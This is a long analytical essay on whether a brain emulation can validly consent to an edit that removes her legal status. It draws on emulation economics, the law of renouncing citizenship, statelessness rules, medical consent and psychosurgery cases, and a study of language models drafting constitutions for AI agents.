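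Hanson wrongly puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, points out that they made up about a quarter of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson's point about wages has better support. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* cites Evsey Domar's 1970 argument that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce and wages are high. Copying would make labour abundant, which by Domar's argument would make slavery less likely. But Hanson estimates only that wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware, and an emulation that earned even twice what it cost to run would leave its owner a good profit.

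The historical record can show what coercion costs when workers resist, but not what a workforce of willing copies would cost, because no slave-owner ever had one. The lack of data on docility is also weak evidence that buyers did not care about it. By Hanson's own account, they paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, and less for one whose owner had chosen to sell, perhaps because they suspected trouble.

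Caplan has less evidence. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb. This suggests that frightened people can do difficult intellectual work, but Caplan accepts that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was normally unproductive. His claim that owners would know what each copy could do is most plausible for uniform tasks. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's Econlib post, noted that an owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the emulations' time.

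Caplan also assumes that the law would not protect emulations. Protected status would block the first step of his argument, but employers could get around it if an edit could end that status. They would need only one docile volunteer, whose edited successor they could copy without legal limit. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive emulation could fill a whole slave sector, so the two agree that a shortage of willing workers would not hold employers back. They disagree about how many jobs docile workers would do best. If Hanson is right, edited copies might take over the filing while Mara moves to a job that needs initiative, but on Caplan's view she would face the same competition almost everywhere.

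### If the work goes to de novo AI

A ban on the edit would not stop employers from using de novo AI. Suppose an AI system can file as well as an edited emulation and costs an employer 100. An unedited emulation can then earn only 70, whether or not other emulations edit. Without the ban, she could edit and net 80. With the ban, she keeps her protected status but has to pay for her hardware out of 70. If the AI system costs less than an emulation's hardware, she has no income from filing, with or without the edit.

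Basu's lecture describes the same difficulty for countries that ban hazardous work. In a closed economy, the money invested in hazardous work moves into safe work. In an open economy, it may go abroad, leaving safe work worse paid than it otherwise would be.

There is some evidence of this kind of side effect. Blattman's *What happens when you release people from bonded labor in the Emirates* reports a study by Naidu, Nyarko and Wang of a 2011 reform that let migrant workers change employers at the end of a contract without the old employer's permission. Migrants already in the country earned more after the reform, but employers seem to have wanted fewer new migrants and paid them less. Stronger rights for emulations could similarly help those who have jobs at the expense of those looking for work. An employer who can buy de novo AI instead has even less reason to hire an emulation looking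 for work.

Hanson's forecast largely avoids the problem because he assumes that other forms of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. That was a defensible guess in 2016, but AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. Other forms of AI will probably be doing Mara's filing long before anyone can scan her brain.

In that case a ban could preserve emulations' votes and their right to refuse edits, but it could not keep their pay at 100. They would need income from something other than filing, such as investments or a basic income with limits on copying. Emulations who had kept their votes could at least campaign for a basic income.

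## Renouncing citizenship as a model for giving up status

A legislature that chose not to ban edits like Mara's would still need rules for how an emulation could give up protected status. Citizenship is the closest working model. It usually gives an adult a vote and a secure right to live in the country, and most states let her give it up. Courts have also heard cases about people who lost their citizenship by doing something for other reasons, as Mara would lose her status.

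### From perpetual allegiance to a right to leave

Under English common law, anyone born in the king's territory owed him allegiance for life and could not renounce it. Britain kept this rule until 1870. The rule caused repeated quarrels with the United States because British officials still treated many naturalised Americans as the king's subjects, and the Royal Navy took some of them off American ships by force.

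Americans were slow to accept that citizens could renounce their citizenship. Many members of Congress still doubted it in 1794 and 1797, according to the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967). By 1818 almost no one doubted it, but several judges had indicated that citizens could not use the right until Congress passed a law allowing it. A bill debated that year would have let people renounce in writing before a district court and then leave the country. Congressman Lowndes of South Carolina objected that if Congress could decide how citizens gave up their citizenship, it had "only one step further to go" before it named acts from which officials could presume that a citizen had given it up. The House defeated the bill.

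In the Expatriation Act of 1868, which the U.S. Code's *Loss of Nationality* (2024) reprints, Congress declared that giving up one's nationality is "a natural and inherent right of all people". Congress wanted to protect immigrants whom European governments still claimed, and it set no procedure for Americans who wanted to give up theirs. In 1948, article 15 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gave everyone a right to a nationality and forbade states to deny anyone the right to change it, but that does not clearly include a right to have none.

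### How an American renounces

An American who wants to renounce citizenship must normally do so abroad, before a United States diplomatic or consular officer. The State Department's *Schedule of Fees for Consular Services* (2026) describes the steps. The applicant contacts an embassy or consulate, which sends information about the consequences, and then attends two interviews. At the second, she takes an oath in person. The regulation in eCFR's *Renunciation of nationality* also requires her to sign a statement that she "absolutely and entirely" renounces her nationality, with all its rights and duties. The officer sends the papers to Washington with a recommendation. If officials there approve, they issue a certificate of loss of nationality. If they refuse, she is still a citizen.

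The officials must decide whether she acted voluntarily and intended to give up her citizenship. The law presumes that she acted voluntarily, but she can rebut the presumption with evidence of pressure. The largest test came after Congress allowed wartime renunciation inside the country in 1944. More than 5,000 interned Japanese Americans renounced their citizenship. Many feared that the government would separate their families, or faced threats from militant fellow prisoners. Courts later found that camp conditions had coerced some of them, and most of those who renounced eventually recovered their citizenship.

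Some Americans abroad have asked to renounce by video call to save the cost of travelling. The State Department refused, partly because it thinks an officer can best judge in person whether someone understands the decision and is making it freely.

A person cannot renounce only part of their U.S. citizenship. The State Department's guidance, *Relinquishing U.S. Nationality Abroad*, cites a man named Colon who took the oath of renunciation but wanted to keep the right to live in the United States. The department would not approve his certificate, and in 1998 a federal court declined to order the approval. No one can renounce for another person, not even a parent or legal guardian. Once the department has issued a certificate, the loss is final unless an administrative review or a court overturns it. The main exception is that people who renounced before turning eighteen can reclaim their citizenship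 within six months of their eighteenth birthday.

On 13 April 2026 the department cut the fee from $2,350 to $450, the amount it had charged from 2010 to 2014. It based its estimates on 4,661 applications a year. The government's published list of people who have given up citizenship or long-term residence had 5,790 names in the four quarters to June 2026, the most since 2020, according to Inland News Today's *Thousands of Americans renounce citizenship as expat figures rise* (2026). In *Thousands renounce US citizenship as expat figures near record high*, Carbonaro (2026) counted 4,574 in the first three quarters of 2026. These totals only roughly measure renunciations, because the list also includes green-card holders and is organised by when the Treasury received notice of each case.

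Between 2000 and 2008 the list averaged 452 names a year. The number rose after Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring foreign banks to report on their American customers. Of the 910 comments the State Department received on the new fee, 880 contained complaints about American taxation of citizens abroad. Apart from people who were American only by accident of birth, most commenters wanted to remain citizens but no longer thought it worth the trouble. The department accepts renunciations made for such reasons, so a person can validly intend to give up a status that she would have kept on better terms, and Mara's employer could make the same argument about her.

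### Conduct that counts as surrender

In 1907 Congress took the step that Lowndes had feared. Its new law provided, among other things, that an American woman who married a foreigner lost her citizenship. Ethel Mackenzie, a Californian with a British husband, learned this when she tried to register to vote. In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled against her because she had married voluntarily and with notice of the consequences, which the Court treated as equivalent to consent. Congress repealed most of the marriage rule in 1922, but the ruling is a very strong precedent for Mara's employer, since Mara also had the edit voluntarily and knew its legal consequences.

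The Court abandoned this reasoning in *Afroyim*. Beys Afroyim, who was born in Poland, became an American citizen in 1926. He moved to Israel in 1950 and voted in an Israeli election the next year. When he applied to renew his American passport in 1960, the State Department refused, because a 1940 statute took citizenship from anyone who voted in a foreign political election. By five votes to four, the Court held that Congress has no power to do this. The Fourteenth Amendment makes everyone born or naturalised in the United States a citizen, and the Court read it to mean that a person keeps that citizenship "unless he voluntarily relinquishes" it.

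Justice John Harlan, dissenting, pointed out that "voluntarily" could mean two things. A person might intend to stop being a citizen, or she might freely do something else that the law counts as giving up citizenship, as Ethel Mackenzie did by marrying. Thirteen years later, in *Vance v. Terrazas* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court chose the first meaning. Laurence Terrazas, a citizen of both Mexico and the United States from birth, was a student in Monterrey when he applied for a certificate of Mexican nationality. The form had him swear obedience to Mexico and renounce his American citizenship. The government argued that it needed to prove only that he had taken the oath freely, since such an oath is inherently inconsistent with remaining American. The Court held that the government must also prove that he intended to give up his citizenship.

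A court may still infer that intention from a person's conduct, but it may not treat any act as conclusive. Terrazas himself lost in the end, because the lower courts found that he had meant what he signed. In 1986 Congress added the intent requirement to the statute. The State Department went further and presumed that people who naturalised abroad or took a routine foreign oath meant to keep their US citizenship (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005). In December 2025, however, Senator Bernie Moreno introduced a bill under which Americans who acquired another citizenship would lose their own, a rule that *Afroyim* and *Terrazas* appear to forbid.

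If the Constitution protected this status as it protects citizenship, a legislature could not treat Mara's edit as giving it up. She wanted money and an end to boredom, much as Afroyim wanted to vote in Israel, and wanting those things is not the same as wanting to lose one's legal status. The employer would have to show that she also meant to give up the status.

However, he can fairly reply that Mara surrenders nothing under the range condition, because her status lapses. In *Rogers v. Bellei* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to impose such a condition. Aldo Bellei was born in Italy to an American mother and was a citizen only by statute. The statute required him to live in the United States for five years before he was twenty-eight, which he had not done. The Court upheld the loss of his citizenship by five votes to four, reasoning that the Fourteenth Amendment did not protect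 someone who was neither born nor naturalised in the country. An emulation whose status came from an ordinary statute would be in Bellei's position. To put her in Afroyim's position, the drafters would have to write the status into a constitution or leave out the range condition.

### Renouncing into statelessness

A person whom no state considers its national is stateless. To prevent people from making themselves stateless, article 7 of the 1961 *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* provides that renouncing a nationality does not end it unless the person has or acquires another. The rule does not apply where it would conflict with the person's right to leave a country or to seek asylum. The United Nations lists 82 states as parties to the convention, including Britain but not the United States.

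The convention also covers loss of nationality that the person did not request. *Guidelines on Statelessness No.5* (2020), from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), distinguishes "deprivation", which officials initiate, from "loss", which happens automatically under a law. Article 5 covers laws, like the one applied to Ethel Mackenzie, under which a person loses her nationality because her personal status changes, for example through marriage or adoption. A state may keep such a law only if the loss depends on her having another nationality. Mara's edit is also a change in her personal condition with an automatic legal effect. By analogy, the employer could not avoid the convention's rule by arguing that her status had lapsed.

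American officials warn people applying to renounce their citizenship that stateless people may have trouble working, renting a home, marrying or getting medical care, but they do not refuse an application for that reason. Garry Davis renounced his citizenship in Paris in 1948 because he wanted to be a citizen of the world. He later returned to the United States and argued that he had never stopped being American. The Justice Department's immigration appeals board (1978) held that his renunciation had taken effect even though it left him stateless.

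The American practice has some merit. If a citizen may renounce her citizenship only once another country has accepted her, a foreign government can veto what Congress called a natural right. Davis objected to nationality itself, so the convention's rule would have made him keep his or acquire another. But no country has to admit a person without a nationality, and other states have to deal with the result. The State Department warns that a foreign government may deport a former American back to the United States.

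### A way back

British law combines the bar on statelessness with a right to return. An adult of full capacity may renounce citizenship by declaration, which takes effect when the Home Secretary registers it. If she does not acquire another nationality within six months, the *British Nationality Act 1981* treats her as having remained a British citizen throughout. HM Passport Office tells staff that she must contact the immigration authorities to have the record corrected but need not reapply for citizenship.

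If she does acquire another nationality, she may later be able to resume her British citizenship. She has a right to do so if she had to renounce it to get or keep the other nationality, for example because the other country does not allow dual nationality. She can use that right only once, and she must still be of full capacity. If she renounced for any other reason, the Home Secretary decides whether she can resume it.

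The limit of one return presumably discourages people from changing nationality whenever it suits them. The discretion does too, since a person who renounced to escape an obligation cannot count on getting citizenship back once the obligation has passed. An American who renounces as an adult has no comparable right. To regain citizenship, she generally has to qualify as an immigrant and naturalise like any other foreigner.

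### The safeguards in Mara's case

A legislature could require a separate declaration to give up protected status, so that no edit could end it by itself. Justice William Brennan argued for a similar rule for citizenship in his *Terrazas* dissent, where he said that a person born American can lose citizenship only by formally renouncing it. Under such a rule, Mara could have her boredom removed and keep her vote, her hardware and her right to refuse. An emulation whose employer edited her without asking would keep them too. The legislature would have to stop using the range condition as a ground for automatic loss of status.

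Mara would have to make the declaration before the edit, because her successor might sign away a vote for very little. An older State Department page advised people who wanted to renounce to return after a period of reflection, and the same delay would give Mara time to reconsider while she still had plans to weigh. The interview would also need an equivalent of appearing in person. If Mara ran on the employer's machine, he could restart her from a saved state whenever she hesitated, just as he could rehearse his offer, so the official would have to run her on hardware that the employer could not access.

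Requiring proof of intent would protect Mara less, because it guards against accidents and small print but not against a bad bargain. If her contract spelled out that she would lose her status, her signature would be strong evidence that she meant to. She might have an argument like Colon's if she told the official that she wanted to keep her right to refuse further edits, because she would then be trying to renounce only in part. But the employer could refuse to pay the fee unless she renounced completely. A person can fully intend a loss she regrets, as Americans who renounce to be rid of their tax paperwork show.

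The standard of proof should probably be higher than it is for loss of citizenship. In *Terrazas* the Court let the government prove its case on the balance of probabilities, although courts demand stronger evidence before they convict someone or commit her to a mental hospital. The Court reasoned that a person who loses her citizenship does not lose her liberty. If Mara's employer could own and edit her successor, the same reasoning would support the stricter standard. The presumption that people act voluntarily is also less reliable in her case, because her employer has designed and paid for the whole transaction, whereas hardly anyone profits when an American renounces citizenship.

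A rule modelled on article 7 would change Mara's position most. She could not give up protected status unless her successor had another status to move into, and her legal system offers only the position of de novo AI, which people can own. Her renunciation would therefore have no effect until the legislature created an intermediate status. The convention sets no standard for the second nationality, so a citizen of a rich democracy may exchange that citizenship for a dictatorship's. A legislature that copied this omission could satisfy the rule by creating a category called "registered software" with no rights. To prevent this, the statute would have to list the rights the successor kept, starting with protection from being owned or edited without consent, and access to a court.

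If the successor had a British-style right to resume her status, she could apply to get it back without undoing the edit, provided the range condition did not bar her. As with limited inalienability, though, she might never want to. The six-month rule in British law suggests a partial solution, because it restores citizenship even if the person does not ask for it. An emulation's status could likewise revive after a fixed time unless an independent official confirmed that her successor had the promised alternative. This would help a successor whose employer broke his promises, but not one who received exactly what the contract described and was worse off for it.

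### What a former citizen still has

A former citizen is still a legal person. Even when Garry Davis had no nationality, nobody could own him, and he could sue the American government. Human rights treaties give foreigners and stateless people the same rights as citizens, with a few exceptions such as voting. Mara's successor, however, would lose the legal standing that lets a person claim any rights, so her position would be closer to the civil death of a medieval monk.

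The contrast is less sharp in practice. Hannah Arendt, who was stateless for years after she fled Nazi Germany, observed in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that human rights proved unenforceable for people with no state to uphold them. She wrote of a "right to have rights", a phrase Chief Justice Earl Warren also used about citizenship in 1958. But her point makes the comparison less favorable to the employer. If losing a nationality can do so much harm to people whose humanity nobody disputes, a legislature should be even more careful about letting an emulation give up the status that is its only claim to be a person.

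Most people who renounce also have another country to live in. The Americans who wrote to the State Department about the fee mostly had homes, jobs and bank accounts abroad. But the first country to recognise emulations would for a time be the only one. If others followed, Mara could leave more easily than any biological emigrant, since a copy of her could cross a border in minutes. A successor who lost her status in one country might then find protection in another that had no range condition, provided her employer let her leave.

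Finally, renouncing citizenship leaves a person's mind unaltered, so she can still miss her old country, regret her decision and go to a lawyer. The law of citizenship grew out of complaints by people who still wanted what they had lost. Afroyim spent years fighting for his passport, and Terrazas disputed his loss of citizenship within months of receiving the Mexican certificate. Mara's successor might have as good a case as either of them but no wish to bring it. A court cannot correct a wrongful loss that nobody reports, and a government that judged its procedure by the number of complaints would conclude that it was working well.

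## What valid consent to a status-losing edit would require

The rules for renouncing citizenship assume that an adult who knows what she is giving up can decide whether to give it up. Medical law starts from the same assumption, but doctors and judges have had to work out when it fails, because some treatments alter the patient's mind. A patient's consent is generally valid only if she has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information and decides voluntarily. In England and Wales, she has capacity if she can understand the information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision.

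Mara might well meet all these conditions on the morning of the edit. She can read the contract, explain its terms and say no. But the edit will change the mind she would later use to judge whether she chose well, and an earlier edit may already have changed how she makes the choice.

### Choosing a life she cannot imagine

An engineer could give Mara a full technical description of the edit and statistics on everyone who has had it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this kind of information is not enough for some decisions. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), she asks readers to imagine that Dracula has offered them a single chance to become a vampire. His followers tell them the choice is easy, but the followers are judging as vampires, and nobody can find out what being a vampire is like without becoming one.

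Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or sense of who she is. Having a child often does both, and Mara's edit would too.

This causes trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, under which a person should pick the option A with the highest expected utility:

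EU(A) = Σ P(oᵢ | A) × U(oᵢ)

Here P is the probability of each possible outcome oᵢ, and U is how much she values it. Mara has never lived without boredom or long-term plans, so she does not know what value to put on such a life. The edit would also change U itself, and the theory does not specify whether she should use her current values or the ones she would have afterward. Asking other people does not solve this. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that other parents cannot tell someone what it will be like to be herself after she has a child.

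Paul's solution is that a person can rationally choose such an experience to discover what it is like. This works better for parenthood than for Mara, whose edit mostly takes things away.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that the theory can be adapted. If Mara doesn't know how much she would value the edited life, she can treat that as one more uncertainty. She might give it a 60 per cent chance of being worth 90 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 40, for an expected value of 70. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa similarly argue that people can form reasonable expectations about experiences they have never had. The first emulation to try the edit would have little evidence. Later ones could look at how earlier successors lived, though they should discount the successors' reports of contentment, since the edit is designed to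 produce it.

Pettigrew's later book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), deals with the change in values by averaging a person's present and future values, with weights she may choose within limits. Suppose Mara values her present life at 60 and the edited life at 30, while her successor would value the edited life at 90. If Mara gives her present values a weight of 0.7, the edited life scores 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48. Refusing scores 60 because her values would not change, so she should refuse. But if the employer redesigned the edit so that her successor valued the same life at 150, its score would rise to 66 and she should accept. Giving weight to future values is therefore risky when the person making the offer can set them.

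None of this makes Mara's consent invalid. Before an amputation, a doctor has to disclose what a reasonable patient would need to know, but the law does not require the patient to know what life afterward will feel like. If consent required that kind of knowledge, nobody could validly agree to have a child. An employer could disclose to Mara what a reasonable person in her position would need to know.

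Paul's argument also applies much less to the loss of status than to the edit itself. Paul accepts that a person can rationally avoid being eaten by a shark without knowing what it is like. Similarly, Mara can understand before the edit that her successor will have no vote, no hardware and no right to refuse further edits. Her consent to the legal loss can therefore be better informed than her consent to the change in her mind.

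### Mistakes that remove the wish to correct them

People usually learn that a decision was bad by living with it. Someone who moves to the country and misses the city can move back, because the move has not changed the preferences she uses to judge it.

An edit to a person's motives may prevent this. Bostrom and Shulman describe users who fail to foresee the drawbacks of a motivational change and then, because of their new motives, don't want to reverse it. Suppose Mara expects that losing her concern for her plans will only make her calmer. She doesn't realise that this concern also makes her save money, keep up her friendships and check whether her pay is fair. A year later, her successor has no savings and has lost touch with most of her friends. She can see this, and may even remember that Mara expected something else, but with her new motives she cares little about it. Reversing the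 edit would make her start worrying about it, which she sees as a drawback.

An edit is most dangerous when it removes the motives a person would use to evaluate it. By contrast, if Mara removed her taste for coffee and later missed sharing a pot with her sister, her remaining motives would give her a reason to restore it.

An edit that removes the wish to reverse it can be useful. Bostrom and Shulman list breaking unwanted habits and keeping promises among the benefits of editing motives. A smoker who removes his craving won't want it back, which is why he removed it. A successor's lack of any wish to reverse an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit was good, since the wish would also be absent after an edit whose effects were badly predicted.

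Mara could make errors easier to see by writing down what she expects before the edit. She might predict that her successor will still visit her sister every month and will object to a pay cut. An outsider could check these predictions later without asking the successor whether she is satisfied. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that might accidentally remove the will to reverse them.

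### Consent that an earlier edit produced

Bostrom and Shulman expect pressure to modify one's mind to come from employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family. They particularly worry about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction. Courts have long experience with such pressure, and an examiner can look for it by asking what would happen if Mara refused. If her employer would cut off her hosting or dismiss her, the threat is evidence that her consent is not voluntary. It is harder to decide what to do about pressure that no single person applies, such as falling pay for clerks who have not edited their minds.

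An employer could get Mara's consent to a status-losing edit without threatening her, by first making her more agreeable. Suppose he offers her a small edit that does this and truthfully explains that it will reduce friction with her colleagues. It does not affect her memory, intelligence, plans or protected status, and she accepts. A month later he offers her the status-losing edit.

Suppose Mara values the fee for this second edit at 40 and keeping her plans and status at 60. She also finds it uncomfortable to refuse a polite request, and before the small edit made her more agreeable, she valued avoiding that discomfort at 5. Accepting would then have been worth 40 + 5 = 45, which is less than 60, so she would have refused. The small edit raised the value she places on avoiding the discomfort to 25. Accepting is now worth 65, so she agrees.

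An examiner who met her that day would probably find nothing wrong. She understands the offer, nobody has threatened her, and she values her plans and status as highly as before. Only her dislike of saying no has grown, and it is no stronger than in many biological people whose consent the law accepts.

The employer could make the manipulation harder to detect by splitting it into twenty smaller edits, each of which the current version of Mara is willing to accept. American tax law has a partial remedy for this tactic, since courts may treat formally separate transactions as one if they were all steps towards a planned result. An official could similarly treat all the edits an employer had paid for as one change, and ask whether Mara would have agreed to the whole change at the start.

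Earlier edits do not always make later consent suspect. If Mara had removed an irrational fear of technicians, she might consider the employer's offer more clearly. The agreeableness edit is suspect because the employer paid for it and then profited from its effect. If he had already planned the second offer, he withheld something Mara needed to know, so her consent to the first edit was not properly informed. If he thought of the second offer only afterwards, he concealed nothing, so the law would need a rule that an employer cannot rely on consent that his own edit made more likely.

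### A patient who chose to lose his capacity

Something similar has already happened to a biological patient. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by passing a current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Doctors can adjust the current, and when they turn it off, its effects on the patient's mind mostly stop soon afterwards.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received this treatment for three years. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood became normal and his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. The doctors found no setting that avoided both the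 mania and the severe symptoms.

He could therefore live either in a nursing home, mentally clear but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, where he could move and look after himself reasonably well but would be manic and legally incompetent. After a thorough ethical evaluation, the clinicians considered him competent to make his own treatment decisions when he was not being stimulated. In that state, he chose the stimulation and the psychiatric ward. He was then legally committed to a regional psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

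The man therefore had capacity when he chose to lose it, and his doctors did not treat the coming loss as a reason to reject his decision. A legislature could use the case to support letting Mara choose an edit that impairs her judgement. But he had much better information than she would have, because he had already lived both with and without capacity. His choice was also reversible in principle, nobody was paying him to make it, and he would still be a person before the law.

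Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) return to the case in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of brain stimulation. They distinguish numerical identity (being the same individual) from narrative identity, which includes a person's values, social roles and understanding of their own life. In their view, stimulation changes only narrative identity, as a divorce or the death of a spouse may. They think it matters more whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating. This test would help with Mara's edit only if the edit left her successor able to find it disruptive.

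Stimulation can also change a patient's decision without affecting her capacity. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes Ruth, a fictional patient with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that will not remove the cancer. When it is off, she is more confident and prefers a harder operation that might remove it. She understands the options equally well in both states, so a test of capacity would not reveal the difference. Mara's first edit has the same kind of effect.

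Meier and D'Sa recommend asking such patients for their decision in both states. They suggest that if the answers differ, doctors could follow the one given in the patient's usual state, the latest one or the earliest one. Doctors could also show the patient a verbatim record of her reasoning in the other state, or redesign the treatment until she accepts it in both. Each approach has a weakness. For example, the usual state may change after the operation, and the earliest decision is the least considered. Showing Ruth her other reasoning may help her understand it, but she has to read it with the stimulator either on or off, and neither state is neutral.

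Meier and D'Sa do not say which answer is generally more authentic, partly because a device may become part of the patient over time. The choice is easier in Mara's case because the employer designed the agreeable state and profits from what she decides in it. If Mara would have refused the second edit had she never had the first, an official has good reason to reject her consent, even if she has grown used to being agreeable and likes herself better that way.

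### Kaimowitz and the limits of a signed form

In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the Wayne County Circuit Court considered consent to psychosurgery, which destroys or disconnects brain tissue to change a person's behaviour or emotions. According to the University of Michigan's Law Quadrangle, this was the first court case about psychosurgery.

The patient, whom the court called John Doe, was Louis Smith. In 1955, when he was eighteen, a court had committed him to a state hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath" without trying him for the murder and rape of a student nurse. In 1972, two doctors at a state clinic in Detroit planned to study treatments for uncontrollable aggression in 24 such patients, comparing a drug that affects male hormones with surgery on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Doe was the only suitable candidate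 for surgery in the state system. He signed a detailed consent form, and two committees approved the plan.

Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal services lawyer, heard about the experiment a few days before surgeons were due to insert electrodes into Doe's brain. He told a newspaper and sued, without having met Doe. The state stopped the funding, and the court found Doe's detention unconstitutional and ordered his release. But the judges continued with the case because the state could have revived the experiment. They ruled that a mental patient held by the state against his will cannot give valid consent to experimental psychosurgery.

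The court found problems with all three conditions of consent. It reasoned that years in an institution had reduced Doe's capacity to decide, since the staff made nearly every decision for him. So little was known about the operation that informed consent was "literally impossible". His consent could not be voluntary when his release might depend on cooperating. The hospital controlled so much of his life that a lamp in his room or a picnic with his family had become a major privilege.

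The judges also relied on the constitutional rights to privacy and free speech. They reasoned that the right to express ideas must include a right to generate them, and that psychosurgery might damage a person's ability to do so. On this point the court came close to making the right inalienable in McConnell's sense, because a detained patient's consent could not justify the state's operating on his brain.

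The ruling came from a trial court and does not bind courts elsewhere. The judges said that detained patients could consent to accepted forms of brain surgery, and might be able to consent to psychosurgery if it stopped being experimental. They did not decide whether a free person could consent to experimental psychosurgery. But their argument about information is hard to confine to detained patients, since a free volunteer would know no more about the operation than Doe did. Applied consistently, the argument would prevent anyone from being the first to try a new kind of edit.

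If Mara runs on her employer's machine, she is in some ways more dependent on him than Doe was on the hospital, because the employer can decide when she runs, how fast she thinks and whom she can contact. The comparison is much weaker if she owns her hardware and can work for someone else. In either case, the constitutional part of the ruling would not apply directly to a private employer, because it limits only what the state may do.

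Doe later changed his mind about the operation, which makes his case especially useful for designing a consent procedure. In January, Ralph Slovenko, a law professor on the committee that reviewed Doe's consent, had asked him whether he would want the surgery if he were free. Doe said he would, if tests showed it would help. Once the court had ordered his release, he withdrew his consent and said he had agreed in order to seem cooperative and improve his chances of getting out. But Slovenko reports in *Psychosurgery* that Doe had also been reading about psychosurgery and had become more aware of the risks. His change of mind therefore does not show how much of his earlier consent was due to detention and how much to ignorance.

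### A procedure for Mara

California's law on psychosurgery is a useful model. In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), patients and doctors challenged a statute that required three independent physicians to approve each operation unanimously. The California Court of Appeal held that this review was justified even for a competent volunteer, because psychosurgery was experimental and irreversible and the doctor proposing it might not be objective. It did not think the same approval was needed when a competent volunteer chose electroconvulsive therapy, an established treatment. The court struck down the statute for other reasons, including the vagueness of its requirement that the treatment be "critically needed".

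The present version, section 5326.6 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code, still requires three physicians to agree that the patient has capacity and that no less drastic treatment would be enough. The surgeon must then wait at least 72 hours after the patient consents in writing, and she may withdraw consent at any time. Public.Law's *CA Welf and Inst Code Section 5326.5* adds that she may not sign until 24 hours after receiving the required information, and that nobody may deny her benefits for refusing.

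Three assessors could examine Mara on hardware that the employer does not control. The employer should have no part in choosing them, whereas in Doe's case the doctor set up the committees. The assessors would test her capacity, ask what would happen if she refused, and inspect the records of her earlier edits and of any copies on which the employer had rehearsed his offer. They could not detect an edit that nobody had recorded, and they might misread her motives even with complete records. When Slovenko took Doe to a seminar, the participants disagreed about Doe's motives. Some thought he wanted to be released, others that he felt guilty, and others that he trusted the only people who had shown an interest in him.

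The next step would be a reversible trial. The edit would last for a fixed period and then reverse automatically, and Mara would keep her protected status throughout. The reversal has to be automatic because her edited self might not ask for it. Ideally, Mara would remember the trial so that she could judge it by her original motives, as the Dutch patient could when he was not being stimulated. If undoing the edit necessarily erased those memories, she would have to rely on recordings and her edited self's written account.

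A trial would give Mara much of the knowledge that Paul says she lacks, but it would mainly reveal effects that appear quickly. A month without long-term plans might feel like a holiday, and the loss of friends and savings might take years to show. Mara would also learn little about living under an owner, because she would still have her rights and the employer would have good reason to treat her well. The trial also raises a new problem, because undoing the edit might go against the wishes of the edited mind.

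Mara would then need time to think about what she had learned. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If Mara ran at a thousandth of normal human speed, California's 72 hours would give her just over four minutes to think. The law should therefore measure the wait in subjective time and count only the hours when she was awake, not working and free to contact other people. It would also need a minimum in ordinary time, because at a thousand times normal speed, thirty subjective days would pass in about 43 minutes, before her sister or a biological lawyer could give her useful advice.

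Waiting would help if Mara were excited by the fee or had not yet understood the risks. But it would not remove a stable preference that an earlier edit had installed. If the employer had made her more agreeable, she would be just as agreeable after a month, and an official might mistake her consistency for a sign that the decision was her own.

Finally, Mara should consent separately to the edit and to the loss of her protected status. The Dutch patient could not have had the physical benefits of stimulation without the mania, but if a rule required a separate declaration to give up protected status, Mara could agree to the edit and keep that status.

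The employer should also have to state what he would pay for the edit alone and what he would pay if Mara gave up her status too. If he offered $10,000 for the first and $50,000 for the second, Mara could see that most of the money was for the power to own and edit her successor. But the official could not tell whether $10,000 was an honest price. An employer who wanted that power could offer so little for the edit alone that Mara would never seriously consider it.

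## Whether consent binds edited versions, copies and descendants

Even a careful procedure records only what Mara wanted before the edit, but the mind that the edit produces has to live with her decision. Lawyers rarely have to ask whether the person who consented and the person who lives with the result are the same. A recent experiment in which language models wrote laws for AI agents suggests that this question is easy to miss.

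In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 simulated constitutional assemblies with six families of language model. In each session, a single model played every character, including a neutral secretary and five debaters with fixed outlooks, such as a libertarian and a communitarian. Half the sessions also included an authoritarian called the Hegemon. The debaters drafted articles separately, criticised each other's anonymised proposals and made final arguments. The secretary then wrote a short constitution for a nation of AI agents, and the debaters voted on it line by line.

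The constitutions contained 627 clauses, 49 of which dealt with self-modification. Forty-one of those made it a right, four restricted it and none banned it. Rules on consent appeared in 35 of the 40 sessions. Some required an agent's consent before anyone could rewrite its values, merge it with another agent or return it to an earlier state. But no clause addressed whether consent given before such a change still binds the entity that exists after it. Ricaud and Galushko point out that the human doctrine of consent, which the models borrowed, assumes that the person who agrees to something will survive it.

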